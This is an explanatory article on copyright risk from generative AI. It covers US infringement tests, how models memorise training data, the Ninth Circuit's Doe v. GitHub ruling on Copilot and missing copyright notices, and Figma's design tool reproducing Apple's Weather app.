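# Copyright risk from generative AI in code, art, interface design and other creative work

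## How copyright judges copying, and how a model comes to copy

Generative AI systems produce text, code, pictures, music and software interfaces in response to written prompts. Developers train them by running very large numbers of existing works through a statistical model and adjusting the model until it can produce similar material. Copyright covers many of those works, and their owners have sued over both the training, which uses their works without permission, and the output, which sometimes closely resembles a work in the training data. Dozens of suits were pending in the United States when the U.S. Copyright Office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025), and the Office's call for comments had drawn more than 10,000 replies.

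Courts decide AI copyright cases with tests developed in earlier cases about songs, plays, fabric patterns and video games. Many of the leading AI suits are in California, where federal trial courts follow the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. The model jury instructions on that court's website are a good first guide because they state the law plainly, though trial judges adapt them to each case.

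### The steps of an infringement claim

A copyright owner can stop others from reproducing a work, distributing it, performing or displaying it in public, or making derivative works from it, such as a film of a novel. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.1 Preliminary Instruction—Copyright*, an owner who sues must show that, more probably than not, they own the copyright, the defendant copied protected elements of the work, and the defendant caused the infringement.

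Ownership is seldom hard to establish, because copyright arises as soon as an author fixes a work in tangible form. The work must be the author's own and show a small degree of creativity, but it does not have to be novel. If a songwriter writes a song that closely resembles an older one without copying it, the new song can have its own copyright and does not infringe the older one. An owner who claims infringement has to prove copying, because resemblance alone is not infringement.

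In copyright law, copying has two parts, and much of the confusion about AI comes from conflating them. Copying in fact means that the maker of the later work drew on the earlier one. Unlawful appropriation means that the maker took enough protected expression, which is judged by comparing the works. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the two in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a case about the opening of "Stairway to Heaven".

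A copyright owner can sometimes prove copying in fact directly, for example with an admission. Otherwise, the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity* allows the owner to prove it indirectly, by showing either that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar, or that the works are so strikingly similar that coincidence, independent creation and a common source are not believable explanations.

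Access means a reasonable opportunity to see, read or hear the earlier work before making the later one. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined*, an owner can trace a chain of events from the work to the defendant or show that the work circulated widely, but its presence on a website does not by itself prove wide circulation. In *Woodland v. Hill* (2025), the court ruled against a plaintiff who had posted photographs on Instagram and could only speculate that the defendant had come across them. With a generative model, the dispute in practice is over what the training data contained, because the developer's computers have processed every work in it. The developer can find out what it contained, but the owner often cannot. The user who publishes the output may never have seen the earlier work, but that is a weak defense by itself, since courts have long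 accepted that a songwriter can copy subconsciously.

Access and similarity together raise a presumption of copying, which the defendant may rebut. In a 1971 dispute over jewelled bee pins, the defendants had access to the plaintiff's pin and theirs obviously resembled it, yet the appeal court upheld a finding that they had designed it independently. A developer whose training data included the work will find it harder to argue independent design, but the argument may still succeed because some prompts describe a subject so common that any competent illustrator would produce something similar.

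*Skidmore* also abandoned the "inverse ratio" rule that earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had applied. Under that rule, strong proof of access lowered the amount of similarity an owner had to show. The court decided the case en banc, in a larger panel that can overrule the court's own precedents. So an owner who proves that a developer trained on a novel must still show that a particular output took protected expression from it, and the proof of training does not lower the similarity required. Courts also disregard copying so slight that an average audience would not recognise the source.

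### Ideas, stock elements and expression

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The Ninth Circuit, in its preliminary instruction, calls expression the "how" and the idea, fact or procedure the "what". Anyone may write a novel about a shipwreck or build a program that sorts invoices. But a work can be described at many levels, from "a shipwreck" down to its exact sentences, and no rule sets the level at which idea becomes expression. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

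Two doctrines settle some of the easier cases. Where an idea can be expressed in only one way, idea and expression merge, and courts will not protect the expression because that would give someone ownership of the idea. A button labelled "Save" that saves a file would be a simple example. The second doctrine covers stock elements, or *scènes à faire*, which a subject makes indispensable or at least standard. In a 1988 case about home-computer karate games, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that the features in dispute followed from the sport. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity—Extrinsic Test; Intrinsic Test*, expression of this kind has only "thin" protection, against virtually identical copying, which matters a great deal for app interfaces.

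Copyright can protect a combination of ordinary parts. In the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), a case about a tattoo, Judges Kim Wardlaw and Anthony Johnstone reviewed the main precedents. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court let a publisher take names and numbers from another company's telephone directory, because facts are free to all and an alphabetical list involves no creative choice. A more inventive selection or arrangement of the same facts could have been protected. In *Roth Greeting Cards* (1970), the Ninth Circuit protected cards built from common phrases because the combination of words, lettering and drawings was original, even though the pieces were not. That principle matters a great deal in disputes about pictures and screens, where almost every component is familiar by itself.

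### Who judges similarity, and how

Setting aside the unprotected parts is called filtration. Someone then has to decide whether what remains is too similar. Under the traditional American method, the ordinary observer test, the question is whether an ordinary person, comparing the works without expert help, would think that the second maker had taken from the first. But an ordinary person may well react to elements that filtration should have removed.

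The Ninth Circuit's answer is a test in two parts, and an owner must pass both. The extrinsic test is objective. It lists specific expressive elements, filters out the unprotected ones and compares the rest, with expert witnesses if need be, and a judge can end the case there if too little matches. The intrinsic test belongs to the jury. Jurors ask whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find the works substantially similar in "total concept and feel", and they hear no experts on the point. (For software, some courts use a more elaborate procedure, abstraction-filtration-comparison, which comes up with the GitHub Copilot suit.)

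*Sedlik* shows how widely the two halves can diverge. In 1989 Jeffrey Sedlik took a well-known photograph of the jazz musician Miles Davis with a finger raised to his lips. Katherine Von Drachenberg, a television tattoo artist known as Kat Von D, traced it on a light box, made a stencil and tattooed the image on a friend's arm. Her shop advertised the result as "100% exactly the same as the reference". After a trial in 2024, the jury, which had inspected the tattoo on the arm itself, found no substantial similarity. Three appeal judges let the verdict stand in January 2026 because precedent barred them from second-guessing a jury on the intrinsic test. Two of them, Wardlaw and Johnstone, wrote separately that they would otherwise have found infringement. Johnstone listed what the tattoo shared with the photograph, all of which Sedlik had chosen or directed: the arrangement of the fingers,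 the facial expression, the styling of the hair, the shadows and highlights, the angle and the focus.

Their complaint about the test goes beyond the one verdict. The Copyright Act excludes any "concept" from protection, yet the intrinsic test asks jurors to compare concepts. The test also favors defendants. A defendant can win before trial on the extrinsic test and can appeal on it after losing, whereas an owner nearly always has to face a jury and has no real appeal if the jurors see no resemblance. The court has never reversed a verdict of no infringement under the intrinsic test. The trial judge had defended the test because its whole point is to get the view of an ordinary person without expert help. That defense has some merit, since pictures are made for ordinary people.

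In June the court vacated the January opinion and granted a rehearing by a larger panel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review* (2026). Sedlik's lawyers then urged that panel to drop the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. No report of a ruling had appeared by early December 2026. The two-part test remains the law for now because it comes from older decisions. The IP Policy Institute's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026) describes the case's possible effects as significant within the Ninth Circuit and beyond. If the court drops the intrinsic test, the owner of a picture that an AI model has closely reproduced could more easily win without a trial.

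Courts in the European Union ask whether the later work recognisably reproduces elements that express the author's own intellectual creation. British courts ask whether the defendant took the whole or a substantial part of the work, and they give more weight to the quality of what was taken than to its quantity. Chinese courts usually look for access plus substantial similarity, which is close to the American test.

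### Two pictures of a fox

Suppose an illustrator paints a fox in a red coat under a street lamp and posts the picture online. A year later a greeting-card company types "a fox in a red coat under a street lamp" into an image generator and prints what comes out. The illustrator sues. (All of this is invented.)

| The illustrator's picture | What it is | The company's card |
|---|---|---|
| A fox in a red coat under a street lamp | Idea | The same |
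| Night, wet pavement, a pool of yellow light | Stock, for any street-lamp scene | The same |
| The fox stands upright like a person; pointed ears, bushy tail | Stock, for clothed animals and for foxes | The same |
| It looks back over one shoulder with a paw on the post | Expression | It faces the viewer, paws in pockets |
| The coat is far too big and the hem trails in a puddle | Expression | The coat fits |
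| The post bends over the fox like a question mark | Expression | The post is straight |
| The viewer looks up from the level of the puddle | Expression | Eye level |
| The puddle reflects the lamp but not the fox | Expression | No reflection |

A pose or a low viewpoint alone might get little protection. The illustrator mostly owns the combination in the lower rows, much as Sedlik's claim rested on the choices he combined in one portrait. The card may seem just like the painting to people only because of features that anyone is free to use. Without the first three rows, the two pictures have nothing in common, so the claim fails the extrinsic test and need not go to a jury. It fails even if the illustrator can prove that the painting was in the training data.

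If the model instead returns a fox in a green coat, in falling snow, but with the hem trailing in a puddle, the post bent over like a question mark, the viewer looking up from the ground and the puddle reflecting the lamp without the fox, it has kept nearly all of the original's expression. The missing reflection is a creative choice, and it is also good evidence of copying in fact, because two people would be unlikely to come up with it independently. The green coat and the snow do not help the company much, since courts do not excuse copying just because the copyist changed other parts. A card with only the bent post and the trailing hem would fall between these two, and two juries could easily disagree about it.

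### How a model learns, and why it sometimes memorises

Training explains how an image generator could produce the second card. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that start out random. Training software feeds in an example, measures how far the network's answer is from the right one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have brought the answer closer. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

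A text model is trained to predict what comes next. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. At each position in a page of Jane Austen, for example, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token Austen used. To generate text, the system uses the same network to predict what follows the prompt, picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. Given "Twinkle twinkle", a text model will most likely continue with "little star".

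Some image models work the same way, reading the tokens of a caption and then predicting tokens that stand for parts of a picture. Diffusion models are another common kind. Developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train the network to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise and a caption and removes noise until an image is left. Both kinds generate pictures using only the weights and the prompt, without looking up a stored file of the illustrator's fox.

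Developers want the weights to capture general patterns that apply to new pictures, such as how lamplight falls on fur, but training can also capture specific ones. The U.S. Copyright Office relies on the researchers A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who point out that a learned pattern can be highly abstract or highly specific, and that at the specific extreme the pattern is the training work itself. A model that has memorised a work in this way can closely reproduce all or a large part of it. One test the Office cites used the linguist Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", whose words are unlikely to follow one another in ordinary English. Yet Meta's Llama 3 gave "green" a 20% probability after "Colorless", and gave each word after that more than 90%.

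Duplicates in the training data make memorisation more likely. Training on a picture once shifts the model's weights slightly towards reproducing it, and training on millions of other pictures then blurs the effect. If the data contains 500 copies, training shifts the weights towards the same picture 500 times, and the network can reduce its error by reproducing that picture exactly. The works most at risk are therefore those that people repost most, such as famous photographs, popular lyrics and much-reused code. Developers often remove duplicates, partly for this reason, but some also create them by deliberately sampling favoured sources, such as Wikipedia, more often. The Office lists other influences on memorisation, including the number of weights, repeated training on one example, how unusual the example is and the stage of training at which the model meets it.

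AI companies and rights holders interpret these facts very differently. Google told the Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI called memorisation rare and "a bug, not a feature". Universal Music Group answered that it and other publishers had found 500 instances in which asking for the lyrics of a popular song by name produced nearly identical text. Both sides can be right about their own examples, since how often a model reproduces its training data depends on the model, the work and the method of asking. A section below covers the measured rates. Characters raise a further problem, because a model can learn to draw a cartoon dog from thousands of different pictures without memorising any of them. The law professor Matthew Sag calls this the Snoopy problem: the more abstractly copyright protects a work, the more likely a model is to copy it.

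### Other routes to a copy

An output can also end up too close to someone's work without memorisation. If a user uploads a picture and asks for a version of it, the training data hardly matter, because the source is in the request. This is much like Von Drachenberg's use of a light box. A design tool may also build its output from templates or components that its makers supplied, so customers with quite different prompts receive the same layout. If a template copies an existing app, the designs built on it will copy that app too.

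A prompt that names the work without supplying a copy has a similar but milder effect. It steers the model towards whatever it has memorised under that name, as the music publishers' prompts did with lyrics. People can also train an existing model further on a small set of pictures, such as photos of one pet or one artist's paintings, which narrows its output towards that set. Some systems fetch documents from the web or a database while they answer, and pass the text to the model to quote or reword.

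The evidence of copying depends on how the work reached the output. If the user supplied a reference image, nobody will dispute access for long, and the user plainly chose the source. When the model reproduces a memorised work, the user may have typed an innocent prompt, and the only way to trace the source is through the developer's data.

### Three questions for every case

Copyright disputes over generative AI can look quite different, but it helps to ask the same three questions of each: was the training lawful, does the output copy protected expression, and who is liable? The answer to one does not settle the others. A developer may train a model lawfully on a book and still produce an infringing page from it, and unlawful training does not make every output a copy.

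Training involves copying in the most literal sense, since developers download works, store them and process them. The main American defence is fair use, which excuses some copying that would otherwise infringe. Judges weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose;
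2. the nature of the copyrighted work, with creative works getting more protection than factual ones;
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

No single factor decides fair use. Arguments in AI cases focus on the first and fourth. The U.S. Copyright Office divides possible market harm into lost sales, lost licensing opportunities and "market dilution", the concern that large numbers of generated works will crowd out human ones. Fair use can also excuse a particular copy in the output. Von Drachenberg conceded that four of her social media posts were substantially similar to the photograph because they showed the photograph itself, but the jury found that they were fair use.

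The law is less settled on who is liable when a model's output infringes. A person infringes directly by causing the copy, and courts have held that a website that merely lets users upload and share material does not cause the copies its users make. An AI service fits that description poorly because, although the user writes the prompt, the company chose the training data and its model composed the picture. If the user infringes, the company may still be secondarily liable, for instance where it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to control it. The law on another form of secondary liability, for contributing to someone else's infringement, is changing. The Supreme Court recently ruled on it in a case involving Cox, an internet provider, and Law360's *IP Notebook* was already following the effects on other suits.

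## The GitHub Copilot lawsuit over code

GitHub Copilot is an AI tool that writes code from a programmer's prompts. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts more open-source software than any other service, developed it with OpenAI and sells it by subscription. It runs on a modified version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In November 2022 two anonymous programmers who had published code on GitHub sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot could reproduce code like theirs without the author's name or licence terms. More programmers joined them. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them on 16 September 2026 in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), an opinion by Judge Eric Miller.

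The judges decided only whether AI-generated code that lacks a copyright notice breaks a 1998 law against removing such notices. They did not decide whether the companies could lawfully train on the programmers' code, whether anything Copilot produced copied protected expression, or who would be liable if it did.

### Why the programmers sued over missing notices

People who publish open-source code let others read, use and change it, usually on conditions set out in a licence. GitHub offered its users thirteen licences to choose from. Under two, the author gives up their rights. The other eleven require anyone who passes on a copy or an adaptation to name the owner and include the copyright notice and the licence terms. Many open-source authors ask only for credit in return.

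These licences made an ordinary copyright claim harder to bring. The law firm Skadden (2023) pointed out that open-source licences generally do not restrict how people use the code, so the plaintiffs could not claim that training on it was in itself an infringement, though owners of proprietary code might be able to. American authors also have to register a work with the Copyright Office before they can sue for infringement, and many open-source programmers never do.

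The plaintiffs turned instead to section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which protects copyright management information (CMI), such as the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms attached to a work. The section prohibits intentionally removing or altering CMI without permission, or distributing copies of a work knowing that someone has removed it. A typical offender would be someone who crops the photographer's name off a picture and reposts it. The offender must also know, or have reason to know, that the removal will help or hide an infringement.

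Courts have generally not required copyright registration for these claims, and they can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, which adds up quickly against a tool that makes suggestions all day. The knowledge requirement should limit such claims, but Bersh (2026), in a note in the *Stanford Law Review*, argues that courts have applied it so lightly that it no longer does.

### The examples, and the district court's rulings

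One example in the complaint was a Copilot version of `isPrime`, a function that tests whether a number is prime. The plaintiffs called it "substantially similar" to a function in a textbook, *Think JavaScript*. In a motion that HackerNoon reposted, the defence argued that the plaintiffs had thereby admitted the output was only similar to the textbook's function, not the same work with its notice removed.

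In May 2023 Judge Jon Tigar of the federal trial court in Northern California dismissed most of the claims, including fraud and false designation of origin, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. He also found that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek damages. They then amended their complaint to include cases in which Copilot had produced code that Does 1, 2 and 5 had themselves published. Doe 1's code was under the MIT License, which mainly requires copies to keep the notice. Miller's opinion later called the examples in the complaint "essentially verbatim" copies.

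In early 2024, according to a summary by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, Judge Tigar ruled that Does 1, 2 and 5 could now seek damages as well as an order against future copying, while Does 3 and 4, who had no examples of their own code being copied, could seek only the order. He dismissed the state-law claims for negligence, unfair competition and similar wrongs because federal copyright law displaces them.

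The main claim ran into the identicality rule. Many American courts had held that section 1202(b) applies only when the work without the notice is identical to the original. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed a brief on the companies' side, explained that the law covers information someone removed from an existing work, not information that a new work simply lacks (EFF (2025)). The plaintiffs had made the rule harder to satisfy by describing Copilot's output in their amended complaint as "often a verbatim copy, even more often … a modification", which Judge Tigar quoted in *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024). By a modification they meant a near-identical copy with trivial changes, or a version that recreated the same algorithm.

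In June 2024 Judge Tigar dismissed the section 1202(b) claim for good but let a claim proceed that the companies had broken the terms of open-source licences, as reported in Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*. A news summary on the Linux site LWN (2024) presented the ruling as a setback for developers who said Copilot had unlawfully trained on their work. A reader who had found the opinion replied that it did not say this, and went through the claims one by one.

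A losing party normally has to wait until the whole case ends to appeal. Judge Tigar allowed an early appeal on this issue, and the Ninth Circuit accepted it in December 2024.

### Why the programmers lost the appeal

Judge Miller heard the appeal in February 2026 with Judge Sidney Thomas and Stanley Blumenfeld, a trial judge sitting with the court. The panel first had to decide whether the programmers had standing to sue in federal court, which requires a real injury or a substantial risk of one. The companies argued that the mere possibility of releasing similar code was not enough.

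The programmers won on this point, with the panel holding that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. They had alleged that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies of the code it learned from, that the problem grows with the size of the model, and that Copilot had already reproduced code written by the programmers seeking to represent the class. Judges at this stage ask only whether allegations are plausible, so the programmers have not yet had to prove how often Copilot does this. Others in a similar position can at least expect a court to hear their case.

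The plaintiffs lost on the words "remove or alter". The panel reasoned that a person can remove copyright information only from something that contains it. If one person photocopies a poem and cuts off the poet's name, and another writes the poem down from memory without the name, both may infringe the poet's copyright, but only the first has removed anything. On the panel's view, Copilot is like the second person, because it predicts code one piece at a time from patterns in its training data and produces a new work that never carried a notice.

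The appeal had been about whether section 1202(b) requires an identical copy, and the plaintiffs' near-verbatim examples were their best answer to such a requirement. The panel's reasoning makes the closeness of the match much less important, because if Copilot generates every output afresh, nothing has been removed even when the output matches word for word. In a passage quoted in CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), the court held it insufficient to allege merely "that a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI". Plaintiffs need facts that show a removal. According to CCIA, a technology trade association that backed the defence, the court accepted that close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal.

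The distinction could matter for other kinds of tools, such as a coding assistant that searches public repositories while it answers. If the assistant found a suitable file, deleted the licence text at the top and showed the user the rest, it would have removed the notice from a copy that had one, so this ruling would give its maker little help.

The programmers could also challenge the comparison with memory. If a model's weights contain a copy of the code, as some rights holders argue about song lyrics, the programmers could say that the notice disappeared between that copy and the output. They would still have to show that the weights had stored the notice along with the code and that the companies meant to drop it.

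### The argument about training that the court did not reach

At the February hearing, the programmers' lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, argued that the companies had stripped copyright management information from the code twice, first when they trained the models on it and again when the tools delivered code to users, according to Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026). The programmers' opening brief, *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025), also accused the companies of intentionally removing notices from the licensed code.

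The panel ruled that the programmers had forfeited the right to argue the training theory because they had not sufficiently put the court on notice that they wanted to pursue it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. The ruling concerns how these plaintiffs ran their case, so other programmers can still make the argument.

In one respect it is the stronger theory, because a developer who prepares training data has copies of files with notices in them and could literally delete those notices. But a plaintiff would have to prove that the developer did so, and the developer may have left the notices in. The plaintiff would also have to show that the developer had reason to know that the deletion would help or hide an infringement. If the training was fair use, it is hard to see what that infringement would be, unless the plaintiff points to copies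 in the model's output.

### How each side reads the ruling

The Ninth Circuit panel did not rule on fair use, although CCIA's brief had argued that this kind of training qualifies. The headline of CCIA's article on the case therefore goes too far in saying that the court saved AI training. Further down, the article's author, John Lee, is more careful, writing that the decision is not a blanket defence and that AI-generated code can still lead to liability under copyright law or the DMCA.

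Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the ruling a win for internet users and programmers. EFF had worried that the plaintiffs' theory would create a new right of attribution, so that anyone whose work resembled an earlier one could face a claim for leaving off a name. CCIA made a similar point about people who create and share things online without AI.

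The programmers claimed that the companies had deliberately removed notices from their code. They argued in the *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* that nothing in the text, context or purpose of section 1202(b) limits it to identical copies. The Authors Guild and several publishers' associations supported them. The programmers' complaint has some moral force, since open-source authors gave their work away mainly on the condition that they be credited, and a commercial product may now pass it on without credit. But a duty to credit all similar code would be very hard to meet, because a few generated lines may resemble the work of thousands of people.

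Six months before the ruling, Bersh proposed that courts hold the makers of language models liable under section 1202, but only for outputs that exactly match training data, where the omission is clear and the developer could have avoided it. The panel's reasoning seems to allow less liability than that, because a model can generate an exact match without removing a notice from anything.

No report of a petition for rehearing had appeared by early December 2026. The programmers ordinarily have ninety days from the judgment, until mid-December, to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Either way, two breach-of-contract claims that were not part of the appeal remain in the trial court.

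### The same theory in art and music

Plaintiffs have also brought section 1202 claims over material other than code. A 3D artist in Los Angeles filed a proposed class action accusing Meta of removing copyright management information from art that it used to train AI. A California federal judge dismissed the suit in August 2026 but allowed the artist to amend it, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. The claim concerns training data, which the GitHub panel did not address when it ruled a few weeks later. The GitHub ruling would therefore not automatically defeat an amended complaint, but the artist would need facts about what Meta did to the files.

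Music publishers have made a section 1202 claim against Anthropic over song lyrics. One day after the GitHub opinion came out, Anthropic told the judge in the publishers' case that the opinion supported throwing out that claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The publishers, unlike the programmers, are also suing for infringement, so losing on section 1202 would not end their case.

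### How a court would compare the code

Because the programmers never claimed infringement, no court compared Copilot's code with theirs for substantial similarity. If one had, it would probably have drawn on a method from *Computer Associates v. Altai*. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided that case in 1992, and the Ninth Circuit approved of the method the same year.

Computer Associates sold a program for scheduling jobs on IBM mainframes. Altai, a competitor, hired a Computer Associates programmer, who brought some of the code along and used it for about 30% of an Altai product. When Altai found out, it had other programmers rewrite that part without the old code. Altai accepted that it had to pay for the first version. Computer Associates argued on appeal that the rewritten version still copied the structure of the original, but the court held that it did not.

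The court's test has three steps, called abstraction, filtration and comparison. A judge first describes the program at several levels, from its overall purpose down to the individual lines. At each level, the judge then removes whatever copyright does not protect, including ideas, choices dictated by efficiency or outside circumstances (the computer, the other software it has to work with, the customer's needs, normal programming practice), and anything already in the public domain. Finally, the judge asks whether the defendant copied any of what remains, and how important the copied part is to the whole program. The court designed the test for copied structure, but courts have also used filtration on copied lines.

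Here is an invented function that a programmer at a small library might publish under the MIT License. It calculates the fine on a late book.

```python
def late_fee(days_late):
    # Three days of mercy, then the meter runs.
    if days_late <= 3:
        return 0
    return min((days_late - 3) * 0.25, 10)
```

The first three days are free. After that the borrower pays 25 cents a day, up to $10. The computer ignores the line that starts with `#`, which is a comment for human readers.

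At the most general level, the function charges people for late books. The next level down is the rule about free days, the daily rate and the limit, followed by the order of the steps, and then the actual lines, names and comment.

Filtration removes nearly all of the function. Charging for late books is an idea, and the rule is the library's policy, which any programmer working for the library would have to follow. There are only a few sensible ways to order the steps, and this is one of the shortest. Python requires words such as `def` and `return`, and it supplies `min`, which picks the smaller of two numbers. The name `late_fee` just describes what the function does, and copyright does not protect names and short phrases. Only the comment remains, because the programmer was free to word it differently or leave it out.

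Suppose that Copilot gives another programmer the same function with `days_overdue` in place of `days_late` and no comment. The copyright claim fails because the two versions share nothing in which the first programmer holds copyright, even though anyone who saw them side by side would call them copies.

If Copilot includes the comment, the first programmer has excellent evidence of copying in fact, since nobody else is likely to have written "Three days of mercy, then the meter runs." But the comment is only eight words long, and a judge could easily find it too short or too slight to support an infringement claim.

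The `isPrime` function was a vivid example of what Copilot can do, but it too is a poor example of protected expression. A number is prime if no smaller number except 1 divides it exactly, so the obvious program tries the possible divisors in turn and stops when one works. Many programmers have therefore written nearly the same few lines.

Copying even a short piece of code can infringe copyright, however. In Oracle's lawsuit against Google over the Java programming language, a jury found that Google had infringed by copying a nine-line function called `rangeCheck`. A federal appeals court upheld that finding in 2014 and rejected Google's argument that nine lines were too trivial to matter. A 400-line file involves many choices about how to divide the work, what to handle separately and how to explain it, so a model that returned the whole file, comments included, would have copied a good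 deal that survives filtration. Copies of whole apps raise this problem on a much larger scale.

### Copilot's filter, and what users still owe

In 2022 GitHub added a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. According to GitHub, the software checks a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, against public code on GitHub, and does not show the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. Users who allow matches can see links to the repositories that contain the code, with their licences. In 2023 Microsoft also promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot products if they used the built-in safeguards.

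Copilot's filter is useful, but it detects matching text, not infringement. It will block a routine function that nobody owns, and it can miss a longer passage that keeps the original's structure but changes the wording. The filter also weakens one excuse for GitHub, because a company that can detect a match can often find out whose notice is missing.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling concerned section 1202(b), and the licences still apply when people use code that Copilot reproduces. The MIT License requires the notice in all copies or "substantial portions" of the software. The GNU General Public License generally requires anyone who distributes a program containing code under that licence to release the whole program's source code on the same terms, but this does not apply to someone who only uses the program privately.

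These duties matter when the user has copied something that needed permission. Using the arithmetic in the library function does not require a licence. For a long match, the sensible course is to find the source and include its notice, which takes a few lines of text, or to rewrite the passage if the user cannot accept the licence.

If a Copilot user publishes infringing code, the copyright owner will have trouble holding GitHub liable for it. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court held that a service provider is not liable for its users' infringement without evidence that it intended to contribute to it. GitHub had joined a brief arguing for the standard the Court adopted, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). But Cox only carried its customers' internet traffic, whereas Copilot writes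 the code itself. The owner could therefore sue GitHub for direct infringement, a claim the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* did not make.

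## Figma's design tool and Apple's Weather app

Figma makes software for designing the screens of apps and websites. In June 2024, at its annual conference, Config, the company launched Make Designs, an AI feature that drafted screens from written descriptions. Within days, Andy Allen, who runs the app company Not Boring Software, asked it for a weather app and got a design very close to Apple's iPhone Weather app.

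Apple is not known to have sued anyone over the copy, which seems to have reached Allen by a different route from the one in the Copilot case. Copyright is also harder to apply to screens than to most pictures, because much of a screen looks the way it does to make it easy to use, and American courts have been reluctant to let anyone own that through copyright.

### How Make Designs came to draw Apple's app

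Allen tried the prompt three times and got much the same result each time. AppleInsider's *Figma disables AI-powered 'Make Design' feature after Weather app rip-off* reproduced the screenshots alongside Apple's version, which shows current conditions, an hourly forecast and a ten-day forecast. Gruber (2024), of Daring Fireball, picked out the bars in the ten-day list, which show how each day's temperatures compare with the rest of the period. The bars take a moment to understand, so it would be odd for a machine to come up with them unprompted. Gruber blamed Figma for training the tool on Apple's work. Lovejoy reports in *Figma AI just copies Apple’s Weather app every time* that Allen suspected the same, and warned other designers to check existing apps or heavily rework the drafts before using them.

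Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, switched the feature off. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Figma Disables AI App Design Tool After It Copied Apple’s Weather App*, Field took the blame for pushing the team to meet the conference deadline without better quality checks. According to Fast Company Middle East, Field denied that the feature was trained on Figma content, files shared by its community or app designs.

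Figma's vice president of design, Noah Levin, later published a fuller account, which AppleInsider summarised. The feature used unmodified models from other companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Amazon's Titan. Figma also gave it two design systems, which are kits of standard parts such as buttons, cards and lists, one for mobile apps and one for desktop. They held hundreds of parts, along with examples of how to combine them. When a designer typed a prompt, Figma's software sent it to the models with a description of the kit, and the models chose parts and arranged them.

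In the week before Config, Figma added new components and example screens to the kit, which it admitted it had not checked carefully enough. Some looked a lot like screens from real apps, and certain prompts, including "weather app", made the tool use them. Figma removed the material and stopped work on the feature until it had a better checking process.

If Figma's account is right, someone made a weather screen that resembled Apple's, someone else put it in the kit, and the models followed that example. Figma's technology chief, Kris Rasmussen, was more guarded than Field. In an interview excerpted in The Verge Today's *Figma ai tool apple weather app copy*, he could not say for certain whether Make Designs had been trained on Apple's designs, because other companies had trained the models. GPT-4o's training data probably included a good deal of writing about Apple's apps, and perhaps pictures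 of them, which could have made it more likely to produce a similar layout. The example screens are the likelier source of something as specific as the temperature bars, but outsiders have mostly had to take Figma's word for that.

A company can truthfully say that it never trained a model on a work and still give its customers a copy of that work. A designer who asks a supplier about training data should therefore also ask who made the templates and what they were looking at when they made them.

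This also changes who could be liable. If the example screen took protected expression from Apple, Figma had a copy in its own files before any customer used the tool, and it could hardly blame the customer for that. A designer who then published the draft would also have copied Apple's work, through Figma's kit, without knowing it. Allen's warning to designers was sound on that point, because ignorance does not excuse infringement in American law, although it can reduce the damages.

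### What Figma offers now

Figma relaunched Make Designs as First Draft in September 2024, letting users choose among four libraries of parts, starting with rough wireframes, according to AlternativeTo's *Figma relaunches AI-powered 'First Draft' app generator after initial backlash over fraud*. Figma Make, which turns a written prompt into a working prototype in code, entered beta in May 2025 and later opened to all users, according to CMSWire's *Figma Make AI prototyping tool exits beta for all users*. At Config in June 2026, the company showed layers of live code that can be placed alongside drawings, and custom skills that users can write for its AI assistant (Constantin, 2026, *Figma adds code layers to the canvas*). An AI agent that works inside the design file left beta on 6 October 2026, and customers can give it written rules about their design library, according to McSaveney (2026),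 in *Figma's AI agent is live, what NZ website buyers should ask*.

About a week later, Figma added Specs, a text editor in which a company sets out its design language for people and agents to follow. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Дизайнерський стартап Figma анонсує нові революційні функції* (2026) reported that the aim is to keep agents closer to a brand's rules. Levin had hoped for something like this in 2024, when Make Designs was still switched off.

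These tools should make a repeat of the 2024 accident less likely for a company with its own design system, because the agent builds from parts the company drew or paid for. A small business without one still depends on the supplier's kit. A company's own kit can also contain a copied screen, as Figma's did.

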